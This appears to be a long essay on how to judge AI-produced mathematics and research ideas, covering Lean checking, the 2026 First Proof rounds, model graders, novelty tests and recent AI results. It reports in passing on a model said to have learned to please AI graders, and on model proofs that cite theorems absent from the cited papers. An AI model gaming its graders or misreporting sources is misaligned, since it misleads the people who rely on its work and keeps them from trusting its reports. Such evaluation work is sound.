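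Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the one its author meant. It would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because no such primes exist. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, argues that human judgement is still needed to choose the statement before the proof and to understand afterwards why the theorem is true. The organisations behind Lean and its library could certify the Riemann proof within about a day partly because the library already contained an agreed statement of the problem, which a new problem would not have.

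Castelvecchi reported in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (May 2026) that only a limited range of mathematics could be put into Lean. That range has grown quickly. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes how a team put a famous theorem about three-dimensional shapes into Lean for about $25,000 in AI subscriptions and rented computers. Writing and reviewing the main statements is the one job that Lean leaves to people, but here models did part of it. Mathematicians clarified the requirements, GPT-6 Astra wrote the statements, and it and Claude Fable 5.1 reviewed them over several rounds.

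Formalising a proof can also move the work of checking from the reader to the writer. Fukui, a psychiatrist, submitted a long paper claiming that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer declined to look for an error, because proofs of this claim almost always contain one and few experts would agree to search a long paper for it. The reviewer suggested formalising the proof in Lean instead. Fukui spent months doing this with AI agents, and at the last step he had to write down a claim that his paper had assumed without proof.

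Tests take less work than formal proof and cover less. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, so it would pass forty tests for primes, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Tests also don't check any quality that their writer didn't think of or couldn't express as a program, such as the tidiness of code, even when FrontierCode's maintainers would have rejected the code for being untidy.

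Independent replication means someone else redoes the work without copying the original. It exposes slips and invented results well, but it takes about as much work as the original and misses any mistake that both sides share. Running one model twice is a weak form of replication because both runs may make the same mistake. Three of the failed attempts that Naskręcki studied gave answers that were too high by almost the same amount.

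An expert reader can notice an unjustified step or a pointless result that no test would catch. But experts get tired, and some work is too large for them to check. Fukui describes the refereeing of Thomas Hales's 1998 proof about the densest way to pack spheres. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not check all the computations. Hales's team later formalised it to remove the remaining doubt.

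The cheapest and weakest check is to ask another model. Castelvecchi reported in May that models checking proofs missed many errors and reported some that didn't exist. The model doing the work may also have learned to please AI graders, as Mowshowitz says GPT-6.2 Astra has.

An unreliable check can still be useful as a filter. In the earlier example, where checking a claim takes three hours, a reviewing model might reject 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the right ones. Out of 100 claims, it would let through 18 right ones and 16 wrong ones. The user would spend 102 hours checking these and gain 180 hours of value. On average, each request would then gain about 0.4 hours, compared with a loss of half an hour without the filter, if the user still checks everything that gets through.

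Adding models to a review panel may not add opinions. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a panel of three models that appeared to reject a false proof unanimously. Two had found fault with the mathematics, but the third had failed to run, and the software had recorded the failure as a rejection.

### First Proof

Anyone using the rule needs an estimate of r, which they can't get from news reports. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", because nobody announces the failures. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, reports both successes and failures. It has held three rounds in 2026, each with ten problems whose solutions its contributors had not published.

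*First Proof* (2026) introduced the February round, which it describes as an experiment rather than a benchmark. The organisers posted lemmas from their own papers and invited anyone to prove them with AI within a week. Howlett reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (2026) that five proofs from OpenAI's model and six from Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia appeared correct, although experts disagreed about one of Google's.

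The judging was harder than the organisers had expected. Daniel Litt, who was not an organiser, told Howlett that models would cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said that no human who understood the vocabulary would make such mistakes. Readers who take fluent technical language as a sign of competence are therefore likely to look for mistakes in the wrong places.

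The June round had formal grading. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked mathematicians for problems from their own research that needed an unusual idea and had a proof of at most eight pages. Another expert checked each human proof. The contributors tried their problems on several leading models for up to 30 minutes, and those models solved none of the ten that made the final list. The organisers then ran four AI systems, giving each a single attempt and a 24-hour limit.

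About 30 specialists met at Harvard for two days to grade the 39 answers, without knowing which system had written each one. Two or three of them read each answer and rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection. The top two ratings counted as a pass. A gap in the mathematics was minor if the referee would trust a competent specialist to fix it and wouldn't need to see the correction.

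ProofCouncil, a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that calls several models, received passing marks on six problems. It produced nothing on a seventh because of repeated errors from OpenAI's servers, and the organisers thought it would plausibly have passed. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported its score as six or seven and said some answers were close to the pass mark. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own received passing marks on five.

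The wrong answers often included a believable step with no support, the first fault on the list of recurring mistakes. They explained routine steps in detail but covered the hardest one only briefly. On a geometry problem by Larry Guth, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper of Guth's that contains no such statement. Anyone who checked that paper could have rejected the proof. ProofCouncil's work on the same problem cost $951, and its answer stated clearly that it had not proved the result, so the referees at least didn't have to search for a hidden gap.

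Other errors took more expertise to find. In a problem about random processes, ChatGPT needed a property to hold everywhere but cited a result that allows exceptions. The organisers thought a non-specialist would have trouble finding this mistake. In another proof, ProofCouncil presented a crucial claim as known, but one of its two citations covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a way to prove it.

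Agreement between systems didn't guarantee correctness either. On a probability problem, ChatGPT and a system from the University of California, Los Angeles, both relied on the same kinds of lemma and cited papers that don't appear to contain them. The Los Angeles system also runs on GPT-5.5 Pro, so the two answers were hardly independent.

The Harvard meeting allows a rough estimate of how long checking takes. Thirty referees working for two days supplied 60 days of expert time. With two or three reports on each of 39 answers, that is between half and three-quarters of a day per report, or about five hours. ChatGPT's ten answers cost $117, or about $12 each. Half of them passed, so by the rule, a right answer has to be worth more than ten hours of work to justify the reading. The mathematicians who posed a topology problem had solved it themselves in three or four hours, so reading a model's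 answer would not have been worth their time. The problem about random processes had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks, so a correct answer would have justified reading many wrong ones. A user who knows the problem well may read faster than a referee, who also has to write a report.

One problem resembled "find a good formula for X". It asked for a combinatorial interpretation of certain numbers, meaning a collection of objects that the numbers count. Three systems gave different correct interpretations, and all passed. The referees preferred ProofCouncil's interpretation to the other two, which they called slightly unnatural, but found it more contrived than the human one. These judgments did not affect the result because, under the rules, a correct, comprehensible answer could not be rated below minor revisions. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for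 testing whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

First Proof (2026) published the results of its third round on 14 October. The human proofs could now be up to 12 pages long, and the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately.

| Round | Longest human proof | Judging | OpenAI's entry | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 5 pages | Informal discussion | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 (Aletheia) |
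| June 2026 | 8 pages | About 30 referees | 5 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 (ProofCouncil) |
| October 2026 | 12 pages | 30 referees | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 (ProofCouncil) |

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the June and October results because both the problems and the scoring changed. Still, the systems did better on problems with longer human proofs. They also got cheaper, with OpenAI's ten answers costing $36 in October, less than a third of the June price, but grading still took 30 people two days.

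*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) explains that in October, for the first time, a wrong answer could score less than a declined problem, because correctness scores ran from −1 to 1 and declining scored zero. If a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, a system should submit only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. Anthropic's Siege declined five of the ten problems, and three of its five answers passed. GPT-6 Astra answered all ten, and seven passed. Siege's approach left the referees less to read, but the answers it submitted were no more reliable than Astra's. Declining helps most when a system can tell which of its answers are wrong, and with so few problems, the comparison is weak evidence of whether either system can.

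### Using a model as the judge

Few users can call on 30 specialists, so many will ask a model to judge the work. Models have become much better at finding errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured recall, the share of errors a model detects, in papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models found about 30%. In July 2026, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in a test with one error at a time. Recall doesn't count false alarms, so a model that objected to every sentence would score 100%. The errors also came from a fixed list, which may not include the errors in a new kind of work.

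*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses First Proof's June verdicts to test model graders on research mathematics. It also checks whether a proof establishes the theorem in the question. This is a sensible precaution because the Los Angeles system answered Guth's problem by proving a weaker theorem.

King and Worthington (2026) make the strongest claim for AI reviewers in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They compared AI reviews of articles with reviews that well-paid experts had written and that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure King and Worthington could construct. They also list weaknesses that earlier studies found in AI reviewers, including excessive leniency and a failure to recognise new ideas.

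A reviewer of a finished article can point to a faulty table or a missing control. Choosing between two research plans means predicting which will turn out better, and here the results are much worse. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in groups of three. Four researchers scored the proposals in each group from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The discussions, and dropping judgements that the researchers weren't strongly confident about, raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference on these pairs 77% of the time.

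The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60%, with a margin of error of about ten points either way. Guessing would give 50% on average. A single model that guessed would reach 60% about 4% of the time, but the best of ten would reach it about a third of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that any model has learned to judge these proposals, though the gap between models and researchers is fairly clear.

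Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance on TASTE. However, the test has too few pairs to show much about which models judge better than others.

TASTE measures agreement with experts, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked. A model with better foresight than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. The researchers' 77% is also somewhat inflated, because Baig and colleagues selected pairs on which people had clear and confident preferences. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models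 had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

Good writing is a poor substitute for such an opinion. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared proposals from six models with papers that human researchers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The models' proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success, so choosing by polish would miss most of the difference. Expected success is itself a forecast by experts. Someone who wants a model to choose between plans could first test it on old plans from their own work, using ones whose results they know and the model has not seen.

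## Deciding whether an idea is new

Novelty and correctness need separate tests, because an idea can have either one without the other. The word "novelty" also covers achievements of very different difficulty.

| Grade of novelty | Example | Boden's term |
|---|---|---|
| A known answer retrieved | A model asked for a direct formula for the Fibonacci numbers gives the textbook one with the golden ratio | None |
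| A known method applied to a new problem | AI tools search for and find counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial formulas can be reversed | Exploratory |
| Methods from distant fields combined | Claude Shannon uses the algebra of logic to design switching circuits | Combinational |
| A new method | Georg Cantor invents the diagonal argument, which others later use on many different problems | Exploratory or transformational |
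| A new concept or question | Max Planck proposes that energy comes in separate packets | Transformational |

The mathematician Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, attributes the Jacobian result mainly to constructing counterexamples and checking the algebra exactly.

The terms in the last column come from the philosopher Margaret Boden. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity works within an accepted set of rules and finds something nobody had found there, as a chess player does with a new opening. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so people can think of things the old rules excluded. Kekulé's benzene ring did this, because chemists had been thinking of such molecules as open chains.

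Boden also separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to history. A student who works out an old theorem alone has had an idea of the first kind. With a model trained on much of the web, it is hard to tell such a rediscovery from recall.

Real results often fall between grades of novelty. In May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, considers the result a real conceptual advance because the system introduced some small new abstractions. But he adds that the system drew together ideas already in the literature and made no leap like Einstein's.

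### Why agreement on the facts is not enough

In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman compare three finds. In 1974, farmers digging a well in China struck pieces of the Terracotta Army. In 2004, palaeontologists who had searched the Canadian Arctic for years found Tiktaalik, a fossil intermediate between fish and four-legged animals. In 1967, Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a second-year doctoral student, noticed regular bursts on a radio telescope's chart that came from a new kind of object, the pulsar.

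Most people say that Bell Burnell and the palaeontologists made discoveries and that the farmers stumbled on something. Some philosophers explain the difference by the discoverer's mental abilities, such as competence in the field, awareness of its limits and broad knowledge of the subject. On that view, a model without these abilities can't discover anything, however valuable its output. Duede and Friedman reply that it would be absurd to deny Bell Burnell her discovery because she couldn't yet explain what she had seen. They propose that a discovery either reveals a gap in knowledge, as the pulsar did, or bridges one, as Tiktaalik did, and AI systems can do both.

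The pulsar is a weaker example than they suggest, since it takes skill to notice that a signal differs from everything else on the chart. But the dispute explains why more detail about a proof may not end an argument over it. Two people can agree on where every line came from and still disagree about whether the proof is new, because one is asking what happened inside the model and the other what people now know that they didn't before.

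People also disagree about whether to credit the researchers or the model. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), written after the Riemann proof, says that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Whom readers credit depends on whether they think the idea lay in the strategy or in making it work.

Guo judges a person's contribution to a paper by subtracting everything that standard AI tools can reproduce. What remains might be the choice of problem, a decisive reformulation or a new concept. This may be a fair way to assess people, but it would be useless for assessing models, because anything a model learned to do would no longer count as a contribution.

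People who can't agree on whether a model "had a new idea" can often agree on the answers to four narrower questions: whether the result is new, whether the argument is new, who chose the problem, and who suggested the approach.

### Four tests and how they mislead

The easiest test is to search the literature for both the result and the argument, since an old argument can prove a new theorem. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), experts reviewed research proposals, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers as evidence that an idea was not new. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than a match, because the idea may be in an unpublished note or in a field that uses different words. A match doesn't show whether the model copied the idea or worked it out independently.

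Another way to check whether an idea is new is to give the problem to experts who haven't seen the answer, with a small hint, such as the name of a useful technique, and an afternoon to work on it. If several of them find the argument, the model probably saved them some routine work. But the result depends heavily on the hint. "Try a ring" would have given away nearly all of Kekulé's idea about the structure of benzene. Experts may also miss a routine argument because it is routine only in another field.

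Later work that builds on an idea is better evidence of its value, but it can take decades to appear. Biologists largely ignored Gregor Mendel's work on heredity for more than thirty years. Publicity can distort this evidence, because a famous laboratory's result will attract follow-up papers whatever it contains. People also build on convenient routine work, such as software libraries, so wide use doesn't prove that an idea was new.

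The remaining test is to withhold knowledge from the model so that it can't have copied the answer. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would accept success as proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. He has since narrowed his forecast for AGI to within two or three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026).

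In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind explains why general relativity is a hard case. Induction finds a general rule in many observations, and Einstein had too few. Deduction works out what follows from premises but can't supply them. Zahavy concludes that Einstein needed abduction, the invention of a hypothesis to explain what is known, and that language models have no mechanism for it. The history is good evidence for the claim about Einstein, but it can't show what a model can do.

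Several teams have tried smaller versions of the test. 张 describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It once produced the suggestion that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, producing plausible physics language that did not follow the connections between the phenomena. Another team tried to build a model with no information from after 1930, but it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Later information can enter the training data because historical documents often carry wrong dates, and digitisation adds mistakes.

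Leaks like this can make success meaningless, and so can hints from people who know the answer. Hla's prompts included the thought experiment about a falling lift that led Einstein towards general relativity. Training data up to Hassabis's cut-off date would contain a similar hint. Einstein published the principle behind that thought experiment in 1907, and by 1911 he had used it to predict that gravity bends light. A model trained on everything known in 1911 would therefore already have his central insight and need to find only the equations, while a model stopped at 1906 would have to find both.

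Failure is hard to interpret as well. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed Hassabis's test. A historical model may also be weak at everything, because much less text survives from before 1911 than a modern model is trained on. Testing it on ordinary physics problems of the period would help show whether that is why it failed.

Testing models in simulated worlds avoids the leaks. Mullainathan and his colleagues gave a model of orbital mechanics many invented planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different law for each system, and every one was wrong. The result is clean, but it comes from one specialised model and may not apply to a large language model that can write and test its own programs.

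### Fixing the test in advance

*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a 2025 post, lists simple tasks that leading models of the time got wrong. One was a sliding puzzle with six pieces on a three-by-three board. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made impossible moves and lost track of pieces, although it had "double-checked" its solution. But when it was asked beforehand how to solve such puzzles in general, it went on to write a program that found a correct 15-move solution.

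The author takes these failures as strong evidence that the current approach can't reach AGI without a breakthrough. But if a later model succeeds at every task on the list, the author says, "that will not update my position at all", because developers might read the post and train models on these particular tasks.

Probability theory limits how far anyone can count failures and ignore successes. For any claim H and any test,

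P(H) = P(H | pass) × P(pass) + P(H | fail) × P(fail)

If failing a test would make a claim more likely, passing it has to make the claim less likely. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that models can't handle unfamiliar problems. They expect a model to fail a particular puzzle 90% of the time if the claim is true and 30% if it is false. A failure then raises the probability of the claim to 75%, and a pass lowers it to 12.5%.

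Publishing the puzzle changes these numbers. If developers train on it, a model may pass 95% of the time whether or not the claim is true, so a pass would not be evidence either way. The author can then fairly discount later successes on the published tasks, but later failures would be equally uninformative, and the claim would need a new test with tasks that no developer has seen. One solution is to describe a kind of task in advance and have somebody else write the examples after the model comes out.

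People who disagree about whether models can produce new ideas should set the test in advance, because almost any result can look like a combination of old ideas afterwards. A mathematician who doubts that models can invent methods could write down what would change their mind. For example, within a year a model would have to produce an argument that two specialists can't find in the literature, that three others fail to reconstruct in a day from a one-line hint, and that somebody has used on a second problem. The mathematician should also write down how much human help is allowed and how many attempts count. The thresholds are arbitrary, but setting them in advance stops people from adjusting them to fit the result.

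### Research proposals before and after the work

In 2024, Si and colleagues ran the best-known blind comparison of human and AI ideas. They asked 49 researchers to propose new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as reducing bias or improving accuracy. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 49 proposals on the same topics. A model then rewrote all the proposals in one style so the writing wouldn't reveal their source, and 79 experts reviewed them.

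On a scale of 1 to 10, the experts gave the AI proposals 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. Overall, the AI proposals scored 4.85 and the human ones 4.68, a difference that could be due to chance. The human proposals were probably not the researchers' best work, since 37 of the 49 researchers came up with their idea for the study. Reviewers also disagreed a great deal. Si and colleagues split them into two halves and compared which ideas each half rated among the best or worst. The halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

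Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers each carry out one proposal, assigned at random within their preferred topics. Humans came up with 19 of the ideas and the AI agent with 24. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper, and 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing which ideas came from the AI agent.

| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
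|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also finished lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, those final differences could be due to chance.

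Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work. Once they had results, they noticed weak performance, missing comparisons and high running costs. For six of the AI ideas, the researchers had replaced planned human judging with automatic scoring to save money, but leaving those six out didn't change the conclusion. The fall in novelty scores is the most informative result. The researchers were not allowed to change the core of the idea, so part of what reviewers had scored as novelty must have come from how the proposal read.

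These results concern one type of research and a model from 2024. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 on a task with results that are easier to measure, training small models out of faults such as deception and flattery (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). For comparison, 28 experienced researchers supplied 30 ideas, which the team implemented and scored in the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers had worked on. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, compared with 20% for the methods of six researchers.

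The contest was uneven because only the agents could learn from each result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The agents mostly succeeded by what Boden calls exploring, not by being more original. A model that judged novelty out of 100 gave their winning methods 39 for flattery and 42 for power-seeking, and the human ideas 36 and 41. When the team accepted only methods that the model rated as novel, the novelty scores rose to 64 and 66. In open-ended tests, the more novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on flattery.

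*IdeaTaste*, from November 2026, compared more than 90,000 proposals written by six models with papers that people published in 2026. The models worked from literature that stopped at the end of 2025. Two of them had finished training before 2026, so those two could not have seen the papers.

The AI proposals matched the human papers' ideas only 18% as much as the papers matched one another. The proposals had problems in common with the papers far more often than solutions. For instance, one human paper dealt with models that are slow because they keep loading specialised parts into memory. It retrained the model to reuse parts it had already loaded. An AI proposal for the same problem left the model unchanged and added software to predict which parts it would need.

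In the blind review described earlier, in which eleven experts scored 192 proposals and papers, proposals that matched no human paper scored 47 out of 100 for expected success, compared with 54 for those that matched one. A low match could be a sign of originality, but most of these proposals were probably not good ideas that people had overlooked. The human papers did have an advantage, because researchers tend to abandon ideas that fail and publish the ones that work. The six models were also mostly small or cheap ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and didn't include the strongest available. Matching is a poor measure of quality, since Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas and got the lowest ratings.

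Nobody has yet repeated the 2025 experiment at a similar scale with people carrying out proposals from the best models of late 2026. Most newer studies rely on scores for ideas that nobody has carried out, and those scores remain noisy. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas, and their scores correlated at 0.57, so one expert's scores account for about a third of the variation in another's. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. *Ideation Arena* (2026), which collected more than 6,000 expert comparisons, found persistent disagreement between experts and 14 AI judges, especially about whether an idea was feasible.

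### How alike the ideas are

An idea that is missing from the literature can still be one that the same model gives to everybody who asks. In the 2024 study, the agent wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, with instructions not to repeat itself. After Si and colleagues removed near-duplicates, about 200 were left. If one distinct idea in a hundred is good, a user gets about two good ideas per topic, instead of the 40 they would get if all 4,000 were distinct.

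Agents that can choose their own methods also converge on similar ones. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's experiment, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery used the same basic technique, which came from a 2023 paper.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, studied what kinds of ideas models tend to produce. For each of 11,683 published papers, they identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it, then asked nine models for a new idea based on those papers. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. People more often set out to explain something, measure it or find where it fails.

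The instructions may have encouraged this apparent strong preference for combinational creativity. The models were instructed to identify gaps across a handful of papers, which lends itself to answers that combine them. The human authors had read much more and had no such instruction.

Giving each agent its own topic can reduce the repetition. *IdeaTaste* measures how much of each proposal's content differs from that of similar proposals in the same batch. For one model, K2 Horizon, the share was 38% to 66% when the agents knew only the general field. It rose to 77% to 83% when each agent had its own topic, close to the 84% to 88% for human papers. Neither the added variety nor generating up to 17 times as many proposals brought them much closer to what researchers went on to do.

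## Counting what models have discovered so far

Finished results are better evidence of discovery than proposals, and by early 2025 language models had produced few. That February, Cole Wyeth wrote that they had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". He added that they had proved no theorem anyone cared about and written nothing people would want to read even a year later. In April the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that models had memorised nearly every known fact but, as far as he knew, had not made any discoveries.

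Abram Demski quoted Wyeth's claim and asked readers for counterexamples. He had heard a rumour about a chemist who couldn't get one step of a synthesis to work. A model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a change that fixed it. The chemist then searched for the idea and could not find it anywhere. A reader offered a result from Google DeepMind's FunSearch, in which a language model wrote millions of short programs for an evolutionary search. A few of them constructed a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. (A cap set is a collection of points on a grid, three to a side, with no three in a line.)

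These examples persuaded few sceptics. The chemist's story was hearsay, and one reply pointed out that FunSearch's model was only one part of a larger system. Wyeth then said that a proof of any open mathematical conjecture would count, as long as nobody had constructed the conjecture for the purpose.

Another commenter warned that such standards could make progress look sudden. If people credit every shared idea to the human partner until a model can do the whole job alone, they will see no discoveries for a long time and then a great many, which is much how the next eighteen months looked.

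### The results of 2026

One accepted proof would have met Wyeth's standard. In 2026 models produced hundreds, some alone and some with mathematicians.

| Date in 2026 | Result | Announced by |
|---|---|---|
| May | A counterexample to the unit distance conjecture | OpenAI |
| By August | A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions | Levent Alpöge, with Claude Fable |
| August | A non-sofic group, and a result on Ramsey numbers | OpenAI |
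| September | Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations | OpenAI |
| September | Breakdown of the Euler equations with an outside force | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with AI |
| 6 October | Solutions or progress on 372 problems | OpenAI |
| 26 October | The local smoothing conjecture | OpenAI |
| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, with Claude |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic, then OpenAI |

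The unit distance conjecture concerns how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős thought this number could grow only barely faster than the number of points, but OpenAI's model showed that it can grow faster than he thought. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, noted that the model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but he thought no human should get credit for the solution itself.

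A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, and it is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it as closely as anyone likes. Nobody knew whether every group was sofic until August, when OpenAI presented one that is not. Another August result concerned Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before it has to contain a given pattern.

The local smoothing conjecture, posed in 1991, is a proposed limit on how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents a proof of the conjecture, which OpenAI's models found on 18 October and formalized in Lean a day later.

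VP ≠ VNP concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both add up the same products, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign, which makes a fast calculation possible. The theorem shows that no comparably fast method of adding and multiplying works for the permanent. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in a post called *VP ≠ VNP*, ranked it the most important result of the year so far in his field.

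### Where the ideas came from

The Jacobian counterexample has the simplest idea. Some polynomial formulas that turn three numbers into three new ones pass a standard test, which guarantees that small changes in the output can be traced back to the input. The conjecture held that whenever formulas pass this test, other polynomial formulas can reverse the whole calculation. In Bain Capital Ventures' *'Begin Proof' with Daniel Litt*, Litt explains what appears to be this counterexample, which starts from a map that multiplies simple polynomials and makes a few carefully chosen deletions.

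Polynomial multiplication shows why such a map might work. The product (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) can be split into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways, so the product alone doesn't determine which pair was multiplied. Near any one pair, though, small changes in the product are easy to trace back to changes in the factors. This fails where the two factors share a root, and the deletions presumably deal with those cases.

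Litt says the argument takes minutes to check once somebody has explained it. He thinks mathematicians believed the conjecture mostly because nobody had found a counterexample, and that there was little positive evidence for it. The idea seems to have been new, but people already had everything they needed to find it.

People had supplied the strategy for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to make a flow break down in finite time. Tao (2026) explains that their method adds small, rapidly varying ripples to an existing flow. The slower parts of the flow amplify the ripples exponentially until they dominate the flow, and the method then repeats with finer ripples. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could do this for similar equations only with an outside force that was not perfectly smooth. Alpöge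 and Buckmaster, with significant help from AI, made the force smooth. Tao called this a remarkable achievement that pushed a promising existing approach further.

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result within hours, and an argument over credit followed. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that both projects relied heavily on Lean. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, quote Buckmaster's comparison with the computer Deep Blue's defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov.

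The October release included a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs that make it equal zero) determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The zeros that matter lie in the strip of complex numbers whose real part is between 0 and 1, and Riemann thought it very probable that their real part is always exactly 1/2. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver at each edge of this strip. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8, so a quarter of the strip contains no zeros.

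This means the count of primes below x differs from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis would give a limit of roughly x^(1/2), which is about a million times smaller when x = 10^16.

The 199-page proof contains a new sieve, a technique for counting numbers by removing those with unwanted factors. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison work together. Leech and colleagues quote one verdict on its originality, "nothing much", but add a question mark. They also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said that nobody had imagined proving such a strong partial result without also proving the full hypothesis. Both opinions can be right, because a modest new combination of methods can have very large consequences. Human experts had worked through the proof by 19 October, when Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann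 Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that one mathematician found the implications "staggering".

In Boden's terms, the Euler and October results look like combination and exploration. The Jacobian counterexample is also exploration, in an area people had stopped searching.

### What mathematicians understand of the Riemann proof

Six weeks later, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, superseded the partial result by releasing a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of a generalised version that covers a family of related functions. The release contained 175,187 files with about 17 million lines of code and no accompanying paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Reading 250,000 pages at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years.

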